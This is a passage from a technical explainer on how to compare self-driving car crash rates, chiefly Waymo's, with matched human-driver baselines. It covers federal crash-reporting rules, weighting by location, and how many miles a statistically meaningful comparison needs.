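| Sober, rested, attentive and cautious | Any contact except harmless kerb strikes, per million miles | 13.5 | 20.2 | 1.5, possibly 2 |
| Below the alcohol limit | Driver's own death, per mile | – | – | about 1.4 |
| Aged 60–69 | Police-reported crash, per million miles | 2.4 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Aged 60–69 | Fatal crash, per 100 million miles | 1.04 | 1.47 | 1.4 |
| Women aged 30–69 | Fatal crash, per 100 million miles | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
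| Thirty claim-free years, by the insurers' model | Collision claim, per year | 0.021–0.031 | 0.059 | 1.9–2.8 |
| Waymo's trained human drivers | Property damage liability claim, per million miles | 2.2 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Waymo's trained human drivers | Bodily injury liability claim, per million miles | – | – | 1.8, from few claims |
| NIEON | Simulated fatal conflicts only | – | – | No rate per mile |

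## Matching the human baseline to a self-driving fleet

A matched baseline is the rate at which human drivers would crash if they did the same driving as the self-driving fleet and their crashes were counted the same way. For Waymo's cars in San Francisco, matching raises the human rate of police-reported crashes from the national figure of 1.9 per million miles to 8.1.

The table shows how the human rate changes as each step matches it more closely to Waymo's driving. The last two rows for San Francisco and Phoenix come from *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024), whose authors all worked for Waymo. The last figure for Los Angeles comes from applying that paper's correction to the county's rate of 3.4.

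| Human baseline, police-reported, per million miles, 2022 | San Francisco | Phoenix | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes, all US roads | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Crashed vehicles, all US roads | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Crashed cars and light trucks, US surface streets | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| The same, in the fleet's county only | 5.9 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| The same, weighted by where Waymo drives | 8.1 | 4.9 | 4.1 |

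A fleet that crashed as often as people driving the same San Francisco streets would look more than four times as dangerous as human drivers if compared with the figure in the first row.

### What has to match

**The definition of a crash.** Self-driving companies report minor contacts that human drivers would not report to the police. In 41% of the crashes Waymo had reported by June 2026, the collision changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Comparing all of a fleet's reported crashes with police-reported human crashes therefore makes the fleet look worse than it is. Correcting the human rate for unreported crashes reduces this error, but too large a correction makes the fleet look better than it is. Waymo corrects its human baseline for injury crashes using the national estimate that 32% of them are not reported to police. It acknowledges that the share may differ in its cities.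 It makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

Even a definition of a crash that sounds objective can bias the comparison. Scanlon and colleagues' RAVE checklist gives the example of crashes in which a vehicle needs towing. A light knock can disable a self-driving car's sensors, so the company has the car towed after a crash from which a human driver would have driven home. Counting towed vehicles would therefore make the fleet look worse.

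The human baseline must be a crashed-vehicle rate, like the fleet's own. A crash rate counts each crash once, however many vehicles are involved, so it is too low by a factor of about 1.8 and makes the fleet look worse by comparison.

Freeways have far fewer crashes per mile than surface streets, so a baseline covering all roads is too low for a fleet that stays off freeways and too high for one that mostly uses them. Driving conditions also vary by city. None of Waymo's cities in the comparison gets much snow, so a baseline that included snowy places would reflect different conditions.

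**The kind of vehicle.** Most self-driving fleets consist of cars, so the baseline should leave out lorries, buses and motorcycles. Leaving them out has little effect on the rate of police-reported crashes but a much larger effect on the rate of deaths. Motorcyclists are killed far more often per mile than people in cars, so a baseline that includes motorcycles' own crashes makes a fleet of cars look safer. The age of the cars matters too, because newer cars have better safety equipment.

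Police-reported crash rates count every vehicle in a crash, regardless of fault. If a company left out the crashes that other drivers caused but compared itself with the full human rate, it would remove roughly half of its crashes and look about twice as safe. Waymo counts its crashes in its comparison whoever caused them. Counting only at-fault crashes on both sides would also be fair, but police files don't always show who was at fault.

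**Parked cars and crashes without contact.** Police data treat a parked car as a fixed object, not as a vehicle in the crash. Waymo therefore leaves out crashes in which its car was in a legal parking space, although its software may have been running. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data wouldn't include that car either. Including these cases would make the fleet look worse. But the second exclusion can miss crashes that a self-driving car causes without being hit, for example by braking so suddenly that two other cars collide behind it.

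A human-driven car always has someone in it who could be hurt, but a robotaxi on its way to a pickup may be empty. If an empty robotaxi hits a wall, the crash cannot count as an injury crash, however hard the impact. Injury rates therefore make a driverless fleet's driving look somewhat better than it is, even when they include everyone hurt in any vehicle. No exclusion from the data solves this problem. The speed change in a collision doesn't depend on who is aboard, so it is a useful check.

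### What companies have to report

Most counts of self-driving crashes in the United States use reports filed under NHTSA's Standing General Order. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human stays attentive. A company must report a qualifying crash if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

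The company has five days from learning of a crash to report it if any of these things happened:

- someone died or went to hospital for treatment
- any vehicle in the crash hit a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other person outside a car
- an airbag deployed in any vehicle
- any vehicle needed towing, if the crash involved an automated driving system.

For automated driving systems, the order also requires monthly reports of less serious crashes. Earlier versions covered any property damage. Since June 2025, companies have to report property damage only if it is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object. For example, a company no longer has to report $300 of damage from another driver scraping its stationary car, but it must if its own car hit the other one.

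The new threshold can make a fleet's crash rate appear to fall even if its driving has not changed, because a count of all reported crashes before June 2025 includes scrapes that a later count leaves out. The change does not affect crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, so counts of those crashes remain comparable over time.

The threshold doesn't make the reports comparable to police data either. Human drivers often don't report crashes that meet their state's threshold, and the federal order still covers crashes with less damage when the automated car hits something. The order also covers crashes that an automated car contributed to without touching anyone.

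Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that publishes the data, warns that a company may report more crashes because it runs more cars over more miles. The same crash may also appear in several reports, and a first report may contain unverified claims.

In 2026 NHTSA asked for permission to keep collecting the reports for another three years. Several of the fourteen comments it received proposed changes, but it kept the order as it was. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) gives the agency's reasons. NHTSA uses the reports as an early warning of defects, and said that collecting mileage would change the programme's focus and add to companies' work. It also judged reports of minor scrapes less likely to reveal defects. NHTSA can still ask a company for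 its mileage during an investigation. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. OMB, the White House budget office, lists a separate planned rule on assessing automated driving, for which NHTSA would identify ways to track safety outcomes.

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the system version, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, objected that details of a crash on a public road should rarely be secret. Without the written account, an outsider may not be able to tell whether a car was parked, who hit whom, or whether a human driver would have called the police.

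*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that data like these cannot support claims about which system is safer unless researchers match exposure, driving conditions and the comparison group. It adds that the operator usually has the best data and an interest in the result. Waymo has reduced that problem by publishing its miles and listing the federal reports in each crash category, so outsiders can check its counts.

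### Weighting by where the fleet drives

A county's average crash rate can be the wrong baseline for a fleet that drives in only part of the county. Chen and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to the human crash rate in the places where the fleet drives most.

Suppose human drivers in a city have 10 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 4. A robotaxi fleet that does 60% of its driving downtown should be compared with 6.8, which is 60% of 10 plus 40% of 2. A fleet exactly as safe as local drivers in each area would look 70% worse if it were compared with the city's average.

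Chen and colleagues did this with small squares on a map, each covering about 1.27 square kilometres. For every square they divided the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes in 2022 by the miles that people drove there, using federal traffic estimates. They then combined the squares:

matched baseline = sum of (fleet miles in each square × human crash rate in that square) ÷ total fleet miles

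The fleet miles were 21.9 million driverless miles that Waymo drove in three counties up to June 2024. Weighting the human crash rates by those miles raised the rate for police-reported crashes by 14% to 38% and changed the rates for other crashes as follows.

| Change in the human baseline | San Francisco | Phoenix | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes | +38% | +14% | +21% |
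| Injury crashes | +38% | +19% | +34% |
| Airbag deployments | +32% | +12% | +24% |
| Serious or fatal injuries | +47% | +20% | −1% |
| Deaths | +10% | +16% | −7% |

Deaths are rare, so all three changes for deaths could be due to chance, as could the small change for serious injuries in Los Angeles. The other increases are clear, and they all make Waymo look safer than it would against the county average.

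The correction does not always help the company. Most of Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were in the Sunset, a district with a lower human crash rate than the rest of the city, so weighting lowered the baseline at that stage. For Waymo's early service in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, the correction was only 1%. The baseline therefore has to change as the fleet moves into new areas, and a correction calculated for one company would be wrong for another.

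The time of day also matters. Waymo did 40.5% of its San Francisco driving between 6:30 pm and 3 am, when human crash rates were higher, while human drivers did 24.1% of theirs in those hours. Weighting by time of day raised the police-reported baseline by 7% and the airbag baseline by 16%. This estimate relied on 2016 traffic data that covered all roads and vehicle types, and Waymo's published baselines do not include the adjustment. The 7% cannot simply be added to the 38%, because busy districts and late hours overlap.

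A higher human crash rate at night may reflect both darker streets and more drunk or tired drivers. A baseline that includes this night effect is right for estimating how many crashes the fleet replaces. It is less suitable for judging how well the fleet handles difficult conditions, because part of the human rate comes from people who should not have been driving.

The method also relies on federal traffic estimates, which lack road-by-road figures for many small local streets. A square full of such streets gets too few human miles, which makes its crash rate too high, while a square with mostly main roads gets a rate that is too low. Chen and colleagues chose fairly large squares partly for this reason and partly because police often record locations imprecisely. But large squares also blur the differences between dangerous and quiet streets, which probably makes the correction smaller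 than it should be.

### The RAVE checklist

The RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist sets out good practice for comparisons of this kind. It grew out of a meeting of researchers in Washington in January 2024. Its fifteen recommendations cover the quality of the comparison, its transparency and its interpretation.

Scanlon and colleagues recommend matching both the crashes and the miles in the human baseline to those of the self-driving fleet. Researchers can do this by leaving out data that don't correspond, such as freeway driving, or by reweighting the data. They should prefer outcomes they can measure directly, such as airbag deployments, over outcomes that need a correction. If a correction is unavoidable, they should show how much the result depends on it.

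The checklist also advises researchers who cannot remove a bias to choose the option that makes the self-driving fleet look worse, so that readers can trust that the fleet is at least as safe as the result suggests. Kusano and colleagues, a Waymo team, followed this advice when deciding which of Waymo's crashes would appear in police records. They counted every crash for which the company had marked police involvement as "yes" or "unknown", so their count probably included some crashes that the police never recorded.

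Teoh and Kidd had dealt with the same problem differently in their study of Google's cars, by reading the account of each crash and judging whether a driver would normally have reported it to the police. This matches the data more closely, but it depends on the researchers' judgement and on access to those accounts, which companies may now ask NHTSA to withhold.

Researchers should name their sources, describe the fleet and its driving conditions, and explain each step well enough for someone else to repeat it. They should also be careful about using minor crashes to predict serious ones. Reversing into a post and running a red light have different causes, so a fleet could be bad at avoiding the first but good at avoiding the second.

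Employees of Waymo and Cruise helped write the checklist. Their stake in the results does not make the advice wrong, and the rule about making assumptions unfavorable to the fleet works against their companies. But the checklist leaves many choices open, so two teams could follow it and still disagree about how many human crashes go unreported.

### Cummings and Kusano on minor crashes

Mary Cummings, an engineering professor, compared the crashes that self-driving companies reported under the Standing General Order with national rates of police-reported crashes. Kusano and colleagues objected that the two sets of figures used different units and different thresholds for counting a crash.

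The earlier national figures show how much these differences can matter. Including unreported crashes, the average American driver has about 7.3 crashes that cause damage or injury per million miles. The national police-reported rate is 1.9 crashes per million miles, so the two rates differ nearly fourfold even though they describe the same drivers. The police-reported rate counts crashes instead of crashed vehicles, which accounts for a factor of about 1.8, and it omits unreported crashes, which accounts for another factor of 2.2.

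Kusano and colleagues also tested how much the threshold affected Waymo's own results over 7.1 million driverless miles. Leaving out crashes with a speed change of less than 1 mph, after which a human driver might not stop, cut the count by about 48%.

There is still a case for Cummings's approach. Anyone can look up national police-reported rates. A matched baseline requires many decisions, and in this dispute employees of the company under study made them. Several of those decisions raise the human rate. Minor crashes can also reveal faults in a self-driving system before it has driven far enough to be judged by its serious crashes. Nobody knows how many minor human crashes are missing from police files. The estimates for cars and light trucks on surface streets range from 8.9 to 19.8 crashed vehicles per million miles, so the same fleet could look better or worse than humans depending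 on which estimate a researcher chose.

Kusano and colleagues are right about the units and right that the thresholds differ. Because of that difference, police data cannot show whether a fleet has fewer minor crashes than human drivers. This is a good reason to compare injury crashes and airbag deployments instead, since companies must report both and police records miss fewer of them.

### Tesla's miles between crashes

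Tesla publishes the number of miles its customers drive between crashes with driver assistance switched on, and compares it with a US average. Because the customer must still watch the road and take over when needed, the figure measures the human and the system working together rather than self-driving.

The national average also reflects a different mix of roads. People tend to use driver assistance on freeways, where drivers crash less often per mile. Suppose a system had no effect on safety, and drivers using it covered 90% of their miles on freeways and 10% on surface streets. At the 2022 rates for cars and light trucks, 1.34 crashed vehicles per million miles on freeways and 4.10 on surface streets, they would crash 1.6 times per million miles, or once every 620,000 miles. The average for all roads is once every 290,000 miles, so the system would appear to make driving twice as safe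 despite having no effect.

The drivers' ages can add to the error. In the AAA Foundation's figures, drivers aged 30 and over crashed 18% less often per mile than average. If all the system's users were in that age group, its distance between crashes would rise from 620,000 to about 750,000 miles, even with no benefit from the technology. Goodall adjusted Tesla's figures for both road type and driver age, which is the right kind of correction, but it requires assumptions about who uses the system and where, because the published distances do not include those details.

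The definition of a crash could matter even more. Carmakers can detect an airbag deployment remotely, but many police-reported crashes do not set off an airbag. In the Phoenix area, the matched human rate is 4.9 crashed vehicles per million miles for police-reported crashes, but Waymo's safety page lists it as 0.92 for crashes in which the driver's own airbag deploys. A company that compared only its airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes would look about five times safer than it was. But if the national average counted crashes rather than crashed vehicles, human drivers would look safer and Tesla's lead would look smaller.

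Comparing the same model of car with the system on and off would remove the difference in vehicles, but the roads could still differ, and drivers may switch the system off when conditions become difficult. A fair test would need the miles driven and the number of crashes on each type of road, with the system on and off.

The federal crash reports cannot fill this gap. For driver-assistance systems, companies report only crashes in which someone dies or goes to the hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian is hit. How many of these crashes a company learns about depends on its technology. NHTSA warns that a carmaker whose vehicles transmit detailed data may report more crashes because it finds out about more of them. Ford, by contrast, learned of a fatal San Antonio crash involving its BlueCruise system from a social media post two weeks later, according to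 Consumer Reports. Crash counts can therefore make a company look worse than its competitors because it has better data or more cars.

Tesla's robotaxis began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. Their crashes with automated driving switched on fall under the stricter reporting rules, so the number Tesla reports can be found in the federal files. But the files contain no mileage, so they are not enough to tell whether the robotaxis crash more or less often than human drivers. The order also treats a system as automated driving whether or not a human safety operator is aboard. Crashes and miles with an operator should be counted separately from those without one, because the operator may prevent crashes that the software alone would not have avoided.

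Waymo's human baseline for Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 310,000 miles, and 2.32 airbag crashes per million miles, or one every 430,000. These rates are a reasonable starting point for judging Tesla's robotaxis, but Waymo weighted them by where its own cars drive. If Tesla's cars kept to quieter districts, the right baseline for them would be lower. Calculating that baseline would require Tesla's miles for each part of Austin.

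## How many miles a comparison needs

About a million miles without a property damage claim is enough to show that a driverless fleet causes fewer of these claims than human drivers do. Showing that it is in fewer fatal crashes takes hundreds of millions of miles, because fatal crashes are so rare among human drivers. The smaller the fleet's real advantage, the more miles the comparison needs.

### Why the fleet's own crashes limit certainty

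When Waymo's 271.3 million miles are compared with the trillions that Americans drive each year, nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from Waymo's data. That uncertainty depends on how many crashes of the type being compared Waymo's cars have had.

Waymo illustrates this with an exam that 300 of a school district's 1,000 pupils fail. In a class of 20, you would expect six to fail. Ten failures could be bad luck, but only one failure is unlikely to be chance. Comparing the class with 100,000 pupils across the state, 30% of whom also fail, would barely change these conclusions.

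A Poisson interval gives the range of average counts that could plausibly produce the observed count by chance. The lower end of the 95% interval is the average at which a count this high or higher would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the average at which a count this low or lower would be equally rare.

| Events seen | Averages compatible with that count (95%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
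| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 34 | 23.5 to 47.5 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |
| 1,000 | 939 to 1,064 |

Four times as many crashes make the confidence interval about half as wide relative to the count. With 10 crashes, a fleet's crash rate can be estimated only to within a factor of about two; with 100, it can be estimated to within about 20%.

Waymo ran a similar test on its crash data. Over 71.1 million miles, its cars were in 34 crashes in which an airbag deployed, or 0.48 per million miles, against a human baseline of 1.65. With 34 events, the Poisson interval for Waymo's true rate is 0.33 to 0.67. Waymo then kept the human rate the same and varied the number of human miles it was based on. Beyond 100 million human miles the result barely changed, and even 10 million would have been enough for a statistically significant difference. However, more human miles don't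 correct for unreported crashes, and Poisson intervals don't account for them either.

### The zero-event rule

If a fleet averages r events per million miles, the chance that it has none in n million miles is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn reaches 3. So a fleet that drives 3/r million miles without an event has a true rate below r, with 95% confidence.

If the human baseline is 3.08 property damage liability claims per million miles, a fleet needs about a million miles without a claim (3 ÷ 3.08 = 0.97 million) to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower.

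Comparing death rates takes far more miles. NHTSA estimates 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026, so a fleet would need to drive 294 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. A fleet's fatal crashes are better compared with the rate of human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes, which was 1.69 per 100 million miles in 2024. That lowers the requirement to 177 million miles.

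The fleet needs more miles if it has any crashes of the type being counted. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one crash, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three, so a single fatal crash would raise the requirement from 177 million miles to 281 million. The formula tests only whether the fleet is better than the baseline. A two-sided 95% interval, which also allows for the fleet being worse, needs 3.7 instead of 3.

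### Kalra and Paddock's calculation

In early 2016 Google had the most experienced self-driving fleet. Its 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had been in 11 crashes, two with injuries and none with a death. Blanco and colleagues had found that this was too few miles to draw conclusions about injuries or deaths. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles would be enough.

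Kalra and Paddock started from the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale. They recommended simulation and scenario tests alongside road testing, pilot projects, and regulations designed to change as evidence came in.

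Mileage has since grown much faster than in their example. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's driverless total as 170.7 million miles in four metropolitan areas by the end of 2025. Six months later, the total for the same four areas had reached 262.7 million. The 100-car fleet in their example would have needed more than four years to drive those additional 92 million miles.

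Waymo drove those miles as a ride-hailing service on public roads, after deciding by other means that the cars were ready. Kalra and Paddock's point that test driving alone can't practically prove safety before release therefore still holds for deaths.

Paddock's other prediction has held up less well. Fortune (2016) quoted her as saying that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. She was right about deaths and about small improvements of any kind. But a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles estimated an injury crash rate 80% below the human baseline, a difference large enough to detect at that mileage. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), which covered 56.7 million miles, was the first such study able to draw statistical conclusions about more serious crashes.

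Another reply to Kalra and Paddock is that developers already know something about a car before they put it on the road. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses Bayesian statistics to combine earlier confidence in the car with its record on the road. In one example, this cut the requirement from 275 million fatality-free miles to 69 million. The size of the reduction depends on how much confidence the earlier evidence justifies, and the developer holds most of that evidence.

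The saving also disappears as deaths accumulate. For a fleet with 43 deaths in 5 billion miles, the same paper found that both the Bayesian and the classical methods needed prohibitively many miles to support a claim about the death rate. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) gives formulas for how many more fatality-free miles a fleet must drive after a first death before its record supports the same claim again.

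### How much the gap and the baseline matter

The zero-event rule gives the fewest miles that could be enough. Even a much safer fleet will have some crashes, so a realistic plan has to allow for them. One way is to find, for each mileage, the highest crash count that a fleet no better than human drivers would have less than a 5% chance of staying within. The miles needed are then the fewest at which a safer fleet has at least an 80% chance of staying within that count.

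To show that it is safer than human drivers, a fleet that is 80% safer needs to drive enough miles for human drivers to have had 6.3 events on average. Over that distance, a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have two or fewer events 5% of the time. The safer fleet would average 1.3 events and have two or fewer 87% of the time. A fleet that is only 20% safer needs enough miles for human drivers to have had about 141 events, which is 22 times as many miles.

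The table applies this to several outcomes. The crash rates are Waymo's matched baselines for its five areas, except for the fatal crash rate, which is the national rate for 2024.

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Million miles with no events | Million miles if the fleet is 80% safer | If 50% safer | If 20% safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage liability claim | 3.08 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 46 |
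| Bodily injury liability claim | 1.11 | 2.7 | 5.7 | 18 | 130 |
| Injury crash | 3.77 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 5.2 | 37 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 12 | 87 |
| Serious or fatal injury | 0.21 | 14 | 30 | 93 | 670 |
| Vehicle in a fatal crash | 0.0169 | 177 | 373 | 1,150 | 8,300 |

Kalra and Paddock used a simpler approximation, which gives about 12% fewer miles for a 20% improvement. For deaths, they estimated that detecting a 20% improvement would take 11 billion miles and detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion.

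A stricter baseline also adds miles. Halving the human rate doubles the event-free distance needed, so a baseline of 1.54 property damage claims per million miles would take 1.9 million claim-free miles instead of about 1 million. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) similarly requires the fleet to be twice as safe as its target for a rarer kind of failure, which raises the failure-free distance from 422 million miles to 844 million.

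For a fleet with some claims, halving the baseline more than doubles the miles needed to show that the fleet is better, because it also narrows the gap between the fleet's rate and the baseline. A fleet with 0.62 claims per million miles is 80% better than a baseline of 3.08 but only 60% better than one of 1.54. Showing that it is better would take about 2 million miles against the higher baseline and about 8 million against the lower one.

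The human baseline can also change while a self-driving fleet is accumulating miles. Kalra and Paddock pointed out that the US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars became safer in a crash.

### Pooling software versions and cities

Waymo's main comparison combines data from all its software releases and cities, because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each group. Researchers commonly pool data for this reason. For example, studies of automatic emergency braking often combine several manufacturers' systems. Waymo adds that its mileage has grown so fast that recent driving makes up most of the total.

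Pooling miles across software releases can hide a bad release. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had been in three crashes with a serious or fatal injury, while human drivers would have had about 57 over the same miles. If a new release as dangerous as the average human driver had covered another 20 million miles, it would have added about four such crashes, and the total would still be almost 90% below the human baseline. If the fault also caused less serious injuries, counting crashes with any injury would reveal it much sooner, because the release would have about 75 of them over those miles, compared with 13 at Waymo's usual rate.

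The Poisson calculation also assumes that crashes are independent. Cars in a fleet share software, so one fault can cause several similar crashes, and the calculated interval is then too narrow.

Combining cities has the same drawback. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reported a large overall reduction in crashes with Austin as the exception, although Waymo's own comparison shows no such gap there.

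Results from a single city can mislead in the other direction. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta because it had none there in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over that distance, and a fleet only as safe as they are would have none 15% of the time. In Austin, the expected number is 3.6, and the chance of such a fleet having none is about 3%.

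Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer*, a proposal for a regulatory standard, would require a tenfold reduction in crashes overall and forbid worse-than-human performance in any single operating domain. A domain might be a district, a type of road, a kind of weather or certain hours. The second requirement would stop a good average from hiding a dangerous neighbourhood, but checking it would take many more miles. With ten domains, the zero-event rule would require 14 million miles in each to rule out a worse-than-human rate of serious injury, and more if a serious-injury crash occurred.

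Evidence from one place or version of the car can count partly towards the next, just as insurers give an old record partial weight when pricing a new risk. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list by a researcher who had revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem, describes later work on allowing for changes in the car or its use, but adds that strong claims remain hard to prove.

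### What 271 million miles can settle

The next table gives how many events human drivers would have had over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, and the smallest improvement a fleet with that mileage would have a good chance of demonstrating.

| Event | Expected at the human rate | Smallest improvement likely to show |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage liability claim | 836 | 9% |
| Bodily injury liability claim | 301 | 14% |
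| Injury crash | 1,023 | 8% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 12% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 57 | about 30% |
| Vehicle in a fatal crash | 4.6 | about 95% |

Waymo's fleet has driven more than enough miles to rule out chance as the explanation for a large difference in injury crashes or airbag deployments. Errors in the human baseline now matter more. If police miss 15% of injury crashes instead of the 32% that Waymo assumes, the baseline is 25% too high, a larger error than chance would produce at this mileage. Insurance claims would give an equally clear comparison if insurers published them for all 271 million miles. The latest published comparison covers only 25.3 million, but that is enough to confirm a large reduction in both property damage and bodily injury claims.

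Self-driving cars clearly have a lower rate of serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. Three crashes are consistent with a true average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 over the same miles, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Three crashes are also too few to compare crash types or software releases.

It is not yet clear whether self-driving cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a significant result. At the national rate, human drivers would be expected to have 4.6 fatal crashes over the same distance, and a fleet would need to have had none to show an improvement. A fleet no better than human drivers would still have a 5.7% chance of having one or fewer, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance. If the baseline were half as high,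 even zero fatal crashes would not be enough.

If Waymo's cars are 80% less likely to be in a fatal crash, a good chance of showing it requires 373 million miles, which they could reach by early 2027 at their pace in the first half of 2026. If they are 20% less likely, driving the miles needed would take more than 40 years at that pace.

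## Self-driving cars against crash-report baselines

Waymo's driverless cars have about two-thirds fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police than human drivers in the same cities, and about 80% fewer crashes that injure someone. Researchers at IIHS, an institute funded by insurers, and Waymo's own safety staff reached these figures by different methods. Their human baselines agree closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's baseline for injury crashes in San Francisco is five times IIHS's. No other company publishes enough mileage data to calculate a comparable rate.

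### Crashes a reasonable person would report

Companies must report minor self-driving crashes to the federal government, including ones that a human driver would not report to the police. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) accounted for this by reading each crash description. They began with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024 under the Standing General Order. Many described the same crash, because companies file updates and General Motors filed its own copy of every report from its subsidiary Cruise. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents.

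They then set aside 239 incidents that did not belong in a comparison with police data. Some happened on private property such as a parking garage, some happened while a person was driving the car, and some were hardly crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car. Two more had too little description to judge, which left 736 incidents.

For each incident, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. Two of the three researchers had to agree on an answer, and all three discussed the cases without that agreement. An airbag deployment always counted as reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually did not. The researchers answered yes for 80 incidents, maybe for 79 and no for 577. In their calculations they counted every maybe as a yes, which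 makes the self-driving cars look worse.

A rate could be calculated only for Waymo, whose driverless cars had 372 of the incidents in 50 million miles. The human baseline was police-reported crashes on surface streets in the same urban areas and years. Those crashes involved about 900,000 vehicles in 222 billion miles of driving, or 4.06 per million miles.

| Waymo's driverless crashes, 2021–24 | Crashes | Per million miles | Compared with the human 4.06 |
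|---|---|---|---|
| Every incident after the exclusions | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Reportable: yes or maybe | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Reportable: yes only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

Whether Waymo looks better or worse than human drivers depends on which of its crashes count as reportable, which is a matter of judgment. The researchers counted 64 of its 372 incidents as reportable and rejected the other 308. Waymo would match the human rate if 203 were reportable, so they would have to have wrongly rejected 139 for it to do no better than human drivers.

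The federal reports also note whether the police were involved, which allows a rough check. The police were involved in 16% of the incidents that Teoh and colleagues judged unreportable, 42% of those they judged possibly reportable and 68% of those they judged definitely reportable. They took this to mean that their count was, if anything, too high, but it may be too low, because the unreportable group is so large that 16% of it is a lot of crashes. If the same shares held for Waymo's 372 incidents, the police would have been involved in about 83 of them, more than the 64 counted. That would be 1.7 per million miles, or 59% below the human rate.

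A looser reading of the descriptions gives much the same answer. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to apply a similar written rule to the federal reports and classed 26.8% as reportable, compared with IIHS's 21.6%. Raising Waymo's 64 crashes in proportion gives 79, which is 61% below the human rate. Jang also found that the descriptions leave a lot out. Of 512 reports that named a police agency, the model classed 240 as unreportable, almost always because the description didn't mention the police.

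Teoh and colleagues took the mileage from Waymo, so if the company overstated it, its crash rate would look too low. But the 68% advantage would disappear only if Waymo had driven fewer than 16 million of the 50 million miles it published. IIHS paid for the study. Teoh and Kidd do not work for Waymo, though they had earlier written the RAVE checklist with Waymo employees and others.

### Cities and kinds of crash

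Waymo's advantage in IIHS's figures varies widely between cities.

| Reportable crashes, 2021–24 | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
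| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin result is based on two crashes in 0.6 million miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had 1.9. Two crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.4 to 13 per million miles, a range too wide to judge how well Waymo drives there. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 21 million miles in Austin, with 84% fewer injury crashes than the company's human baseline.

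The overall human rate of 4.06 weights each city by how much humans drive there, but Waymo's miles are split differently among the cities. Weighting by Waymo's miles instead gives a human rate of 3.84, which makes the reduction 67%.

The differences between crash types are more informative. In the next table, a ratio of 0.09 means Waymo had 9% as many crashes per mile as human drivers.

| Kind of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
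|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran into the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
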